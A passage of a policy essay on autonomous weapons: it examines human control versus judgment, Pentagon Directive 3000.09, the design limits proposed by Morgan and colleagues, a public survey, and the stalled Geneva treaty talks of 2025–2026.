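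Many supporters of a treaty therefore ask for *meaningful human control*. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in 2016 that such control has to begin with design and training before a war, continue during attacks, and include ways of holding people accountable afterwards. The United States prefers *appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force*. In 2016, its delegation to the UN talks called meaningful human control "subjective and thus difficult to understand". In 2018, it said that human judgment is meant to help carry out what commanders and operators intend. Morgan and colleagues rightly reply that the American concept is "also somewhat nebulous", since somebody has to define "appropriate". Both terms are too vague for engineers to use as design requirements.

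The difference between the nouns "control" and "judgment" matters more. Control is the ability to affect what a weapon does, while judgment is thinking about whether the weapon should do it. The Patriot crews had control but apparently used little judgment. A commander who studies an empty stretch of ocean before launching a missile that nobody can recall exercises judgment but gives up control at launch. The American standard can allow that launch, but a strict reading of meaningful human control would forbid it.

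Governments remain divided over human control. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states endorsed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one policy document, while its wider doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

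In 2018, Britain proposed that people should exercise control at every stage of a weapon's life, from national policy through design and targeting to the assessment of damage after a strike. Morgan and colleagues present this as a fuller account of human control than the idea of a human "in the loop". It would let people catch problems, such as poor training, that no operator could fix in the seconds before an attack. But it also involves more people, which could widen the accountability gap unless someone is responsible for each stage.

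### Limits on the weapon itself

Morgan and colleagues also list six design criteria. They don't apply the criteria to their vignettes, but the missile that homes in on radars shows what each could require.

| Criterion | What Morgan and colleagues propose | Possible rule for the radar-hunting missile |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A limit on how long the system operates without human direction | Stop searching after one hour |
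| Area | Boundaries that operators set, perhaps with a return to base if the system crosses them | Search only the military base |
| Tasks | A limited set of functions, with tighter limits and more testing if the system can target people | Attack only air defense radars |
| Reliability and predictability | Standards to meet before use, then regular checks on data from operations | Pass tests against weather radars and other civilian signals |
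| Information | Operators know what the system should do and can learn in reasonable time why it acted | Show the evidence for a match as well as a label |
| Intervention | Operators can redirect or stop the system, most quickly in attacks near civilians | Keep a working radio link near homes |

The limits on time and area matter most for full autonomy, because they still hold when an enemy has jammed the radio and no one can intervene. They also help with accountability, since someone has to set them and can later explain why. But Morgan and colleagues give no figures, and they say the right time limit depends on the system, the setting and the commander's intention. They admit that designing AI transparent enough to meet the information criterion is "a serious challenge".

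### Directive 3000.09

Several of these limits were already Pentagon policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2017 version, which Morgan and colleagues used, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. A weapon also had to finish its attacks within the time they intended, or else stop or ask for more human input.

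The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the earlier version's standard of judgment, extends its rule about time to cover area, and incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing these weapons. In an official account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) also described the directive's core as unchanged.

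The directive does not require a human in the loop. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines to include those that an operator can override. Yet in the statement to NOTUS, the Pentagon described the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with the text.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The reviewers check the legal analysis, the testing, and whether the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of particular weapons, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the process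 is.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are semiautonomous and exempt from this review. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. A weapon with both semiautonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, so the radar-hunting missile would normally need approval even if its crew never used the autonomous setting.

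Supervised weapons are also exempt from the senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery in its usual defensive role would probably qualify, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The armed services must still test exempt weapons realistically, give them controls that trained operators can readily understand, and certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment. These are sensible responses to automation bias, but the central standard requires only that a design *allow* people to exercise judgment. A weapon could meet it even if a hurried crew approved everything.

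The directive partly answers the question of who the user is by requiring everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. That is better than leaving "user" undefined, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame when an officer authorized the weapon relying on its test results and an operator relied on what the screen showed.

The rules may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This requirement is closer to the language of control than the Pentagon's usual standard, and a weapon that nobody can contact might not meet it. The memorandum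 also makes commanders accountable, but in a sentence about Americans' civil liberties and privacy that does not mention the people a weapon might kill.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision could weaken testing and human judgment and lead to friendly fire. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The new directive was due in early September, but no news of its release seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

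## A ban or regulated development

The Pentagon's directive restrains only American forces, which is one source of the fear of what Boudreaux called the ethics gap between the United States and its rivals. In his 2019 commentary, he takes the fear seriously. Google had dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for image-recognition software, after employees objected to helping the military choose targets, whereas American industry had considered such work a patriotic duty during the Cold War. The Pentagon also followed stricter and more open rules than its rivals. But the gaps feared during the Cold War turned out to be illusory, and Boudreaux thinks this one is narrower than it looks.

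Boudreaux argues that the United States and its rivals disagree about only some of the risks. China and Russia may care less about human dignity, but they do not want to build weapons that they cannot control or that terrorists might acquire, since such weapons could threaten their own regimes. The United States can therefore negotiate with them about these dangers, as it did with the Soviet Union.

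This argument is more convincing for some accidents than for others. A Russian general has strong reason to fear a drone that attacks Russian troops or a NATO ship, but much less reason to fear one that kills Ukrainian civilians. If the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is right, Russia was willing to test an experimental weapon in a city. Rivals probably share a stronger interest in preventing friendly fire and accidental wars than in protecting other countries' civilians.

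Boudreaux considers the remaining difference an American strength because ethical conduct helps the military keep public support, attract AI talent and work with technology companies and European allies. A skeptic could answer that these benefits would matter little if the military were about to lose a war because of its scruples. But Boudreaux also says, without arguing for it, that the ethical worries "reflect real humanitarian values that matter deeply", which is a reason to act ethically even when doing so brings no advantage.

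In research finished a few months before the commentary appeared, Morgan and colleagues looked for exploitable weaknesses caused by ethical or cultural limits in the United States, China or Russia, and found no specific ones. This result supports Boudreaux's view, though a year's research could easily have missed some.

### The case for development

Morgan and colleagues thought a treaty was unlikely in the near term. In 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed 26 states in favor of a ban, most of them developing countries without advanced AI industries. The United States, Britain and Russia maintained that existing law was enough, and they didn't want new rules to slow a technology they valued.

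The co-authors also doubted that anyone could check compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the difference between a semiautonomous weapon and a fully autonomous one is often a software setting. A state could show inspectors one setting and switch to the other after they left.

China was the only major power that had proposed a ban, modeled on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. But its definition covered only weapons that learn from their surroundings and expand their own functions, which probably excluded everything China was building. Morgan and colleagues still suggest that backing the proposal might serve the United States, because American rules were already stricter and China would accept at least some obligations, which Washington could later press it to tighten. They also suggest removing the condition about learning. They call this narrowing the definition, but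 it would make the ban cover more weapons.

Their own evidence about China weakens the argument from verification. After signing the laser protocol, China stopped producing the ZM-87, a laser that caused permanent blindness. It has also shown more restraint with lasers and biological weapons, where it has signed treaties, than with landmines and cluster munitions, where it has not. China may simply have signed the treaties that required it to give up the least, and some of its newer lasers come close to what the protocol bans. Still, the pattern suggests that a state may keep a promise others cannot fully check if being caught breaking it would damage the state.

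The use of autonomous weapons may also be more likely to be exposed than the co-authors expected. They noted that the use of chemical weapons is hard to prove even with physical evidence, and thought that autonomy might leave very little such evidence. But investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered unencrypted object-recognition code from the wreckage. A more careful state would encrypt the code, so such evidence will not always be available.

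The final argument for development is that the United States would "cede the field" if it didn't compete while potential adversaries built dangerous weapons. That is a good reason not to give up autonomous weapons unilaterally, but a weaker objection to a treaty, under which rivals would give them up too. Against a treaty, the argument depends on how likely rivals are to cheat and how much they would gain by it. Morgan and colleagues recognize that competition is dangerous too, and warn of a "race to the bottom" in which states put weapons into service before making them safe. They want the United States to stay ahead while taking every necessary precaution, but rivals will notice the weapons more easily than the precautions.

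### Steps short of a treaty

Morgan and colleagues discuss several more modest alternatives to a treaty. National leaders could make a political declaration that humans will remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. France, Germany and other European states favored this approach. Governments could also agree on how to test weapons and review their legality, and could cooperate to keep them away from terrorists. Such confidence-building measures fit Boudreaux's argument about shared risks, since each side benefits if the other's weapons don't malfunction in a crisis. One obstacle is that much of the research is classified. Morgan and colleagues also concede that states can easily make a declaration and later abandon it.

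The United States tried this approach in February 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, rigorous testing and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had joined by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration may help allies coordinate, as the 2020 recommendations also urged, but it does little to address a crisis between rivals.

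### The rule on matching an enemy

In effect, Morgan and colleagues recommend human approval by default, with supervised or full autonomy where the situation requires it. They also recommend that American forces be able to match an enemy's full autonomy within legal and ethical limits, but do not say that the forces must always do so. "In all cases", operators must have failsafe override controls.

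The vignette about American ground vehicles that must wait for permission to fire is a good test case. The enemy has invaded an allied country, and American forces are "suffering significant damage" because of the delay, though they aren't described as losing the war. Their leaders could remove the delay with a software change.

The vignette stipulates that the enemy's vehicles are autonomous, but a real commander would have to find out, which Morgan and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. Very fast shooting suggests that nobody is approving each shot, but a supervised vehicle shoots just as fast as a fully autonomous one. The commander could jam the enemy's radios and see whether the vehicles kept firing. If they did, they would be fully autonomous at that moment, but perhaps only because the jamming had cut off their supervisors, in which case the test itself would have caused the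 escalation it was meant to detect.

It is also unclear why the enemy's level of autonomy should matter. The software change doesn't become lawful or right because the enemy made a similar one first. The enemy's autonomy can matter indirectly, because faster enemy weapons make each second of delay more dangerous. The commander therefore needs to know whether waiting for permission is causing the losses, which is easier to discover than the enemy's software settings. A rule based on that would be more workable, but it would also permit more, since any army that was losing because of slow decisions could invoke it, even against an enemy whose soldiers approved every shot.

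The vignette also leaves out intermediate options. If American vehicles need one second to aim and six more to get permission, while enemy vehicles fire after two, an operator could approve an entire enemy column at the start. Every later shot at that column would then skip the six-second wait. The Pentagon's directive might not count the vehicles as autonomous, because the operator selected a specific group of targets. Approving a whole column would depart from the stricter default of Morgan and colleagues, who want a person to authorize each use of force. Supervised autonomy would be just as fast, and the vehicles could be limited to attacking other vehicles. Full autonomy should be the last option, particularly in an ally's towns and with software untested in that mode.

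The requirement for an override is hardest to satisfy when the enemy is jamming. In engineering, a failsafe device returns to a safe state when something breaks. A vehicle with a failsafe override would stop attacking when it lost contact, so the enemy could disarm it by jamming. If the vehicle kept attacking, nobody could override it. Earlier in the text, Morgan and colleagues ask for human intervention only "to the extent possible" given the mission, which is realistic but conflicts with "in all cases". A consistent rule would require a working override whenever the weapon is in contact with its operators and, when it is not, limits on time, area and targets that the weapon cannot change.

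Another vignette shows where matching could lead. During a limited war over disputed islands, American leaders let missiles fire at enemy radars whenever an AI system judges that the radars are about to guide an attack. The air battle turns in America's favor. The system then predicts that the enemy, advised by its own AI, will strike every American airbase and carrier group in the region, and it recommends a major preemptive attack on the enemy's homeland. A person still has to approve that attack, but the system's earlier success would make its advice hard to refuse.

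### The public survey

Morgan and colleagues got more mixed answers in their survey than they suggest when they cite it as evidence that Americans understand "the need to match enemy escalation to avoid defeat".

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53% | 22% |
| The US military may continue to invest in AI for military use | 63% | 16% |
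| It may use missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorization | 17% | about 70% |
| It may use such missiles close to civilians | 15% | 72% |
| It may use autonomous weapons when an enemy is winning without them | 40% | 36% |
| It may use autonomous weapons when an enemy is winning with them | 67% | 13% |

These opinions are compatible, because someone can want every country to give up a weapon and still want their own country to use it if an enemy uses it first. Support rose by 27 percentage points when the enemy was also using autonomous weapons, so many respondents seem to think that an opponent's conduct changes what is permissible. The increase doesn't show that they are right.

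The wording probably mattered as well. The statements about missiles mentioned human authorization and those about a losing battle did not, so respondents may have pictured a supervised weapon in the first case and an unsupervised one in the second. Their answers also varied with the target. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.1 to using armed drones to protect soldiers from an attacking enemy swarm, but only 3.2 to using them against enemy combatants.

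The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited volunteers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each one 71 cents. They report about 2,500 people in the main text but 2,047 responses in an appendix, and they analyzed 1,586 after discarding the fastest, the slowest and those that looked careless. Of the remaining respondents, 53 percent had a four-year degree, compared with 30 percent of the population, and only 6 percent were Hispanic, compared with 18 percent. The sample also had too many men, who were less supportive of a ban, and too many Democrats, who were more supportive, so the net effect is hard to guess.

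Support for a ban was also practically the same among respondents with military experience and those with no military or government experience. The averages in the appendix are 3.55 and 3.53 respectively, but Morgan and colleagues write in the main text that people with military experience favored a ban more strongly than others.

### Supporters and opponents of a ban

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons, and the philosopher Peter Asaro has given one of the clearest moral arguments for it. In a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, he argued that people have a duty not to let machines start using lethal force unless a human has judged in each case that it is legitimate. Asaro would largely accept the default that Morgan and colleagues recommend, but not the exceptions to it. If the duty is as strict as he believes, an enemy's use of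 fully autonomous weapons does not justify using them in response, just as an enemy's torture of prisoners does not justify torture.

Supporters of a ban can best answer the worry that states would cheat by arguing that treaties work partly by making a weapon shameful. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against landmines, and even some that haven't joined have used fewer of them. A ban would also give engineers and officers a clear reason to refuse to build or use autonomous weapons.

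David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, opposes new limits on autonomous weapons. The strongest argument for his view is that a treaty would restrain countries with a free press and independent courts more than countries without them. The landmine treaty supports this argument. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear Russia, which never joined. A ban offers little protection in the wars where it matters most if its members leave when a dangerous neighbor arms itself.

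But Deptula's position has a drawback even for a country that expects to win an arms race. Better weapons do not protect it from a war that the two sides' machines start by accident, but agreed limits might. The Pentagon has also had its own limits since 2012 without giving up autonomous weapons.

Morgan and colleagues are closer to Deptula on whether to compete and to Human Rights Watch on how to fight near civilians. They don't develop a compromise that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021, which was to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and restrict the rest. This would allow ships' defenses against missiles, and it roughly follows the survey respondents' distinction between attacking machines and attacking people. It would not solve the problem of verification, because a weapon's permitted targets are also set in software.

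### The talks since 2018

The forecast that there would be no early treaty has held for eight years, although support for new rules has grown. In 2025, 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the resolution called on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiation". In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, up from 42 in September 2025.

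The expert group working on the draft adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to a UN transcript (2026). The Dutch foreign minister welcomed the agreement among 128 states as an important step. Campaigners, however, accused leading countries of stalling, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference in November had to decide whether to turn this work into a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate one within a year, and more than 100 states favored a new law. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia kept objecting through an all-night session, and the attempt failed on November 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026),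 which summarizes the *Guardian*'s reporting. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty.

The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

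Any ban or regulation will need to define autonomous weapons, and experts still disagree about the definition. In October, Horowitz and Kahn advised asking how autonomous a weapon is. That makes sense for lawmakers overseeing the Pentagon, but it makes a ban harder to write, because a ban must specify which weapons are forbidden and which are allowed. China's earlier proposal shows how a state can support a ban while defining the forbidden weapons so that its own are still allowed.

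Supporters could leave Geneva and negotiate among themselves, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. They could write a strict text without Russia's consent, but the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably not join. If supporters remain in Geneva, the most likely result is close to the political declaration that Morgan and colleagues discussed in 2020. Unlike the American declaration of 2023, it would have the consent of Russia and China, but either country could block any wording that constrained its own weapons.
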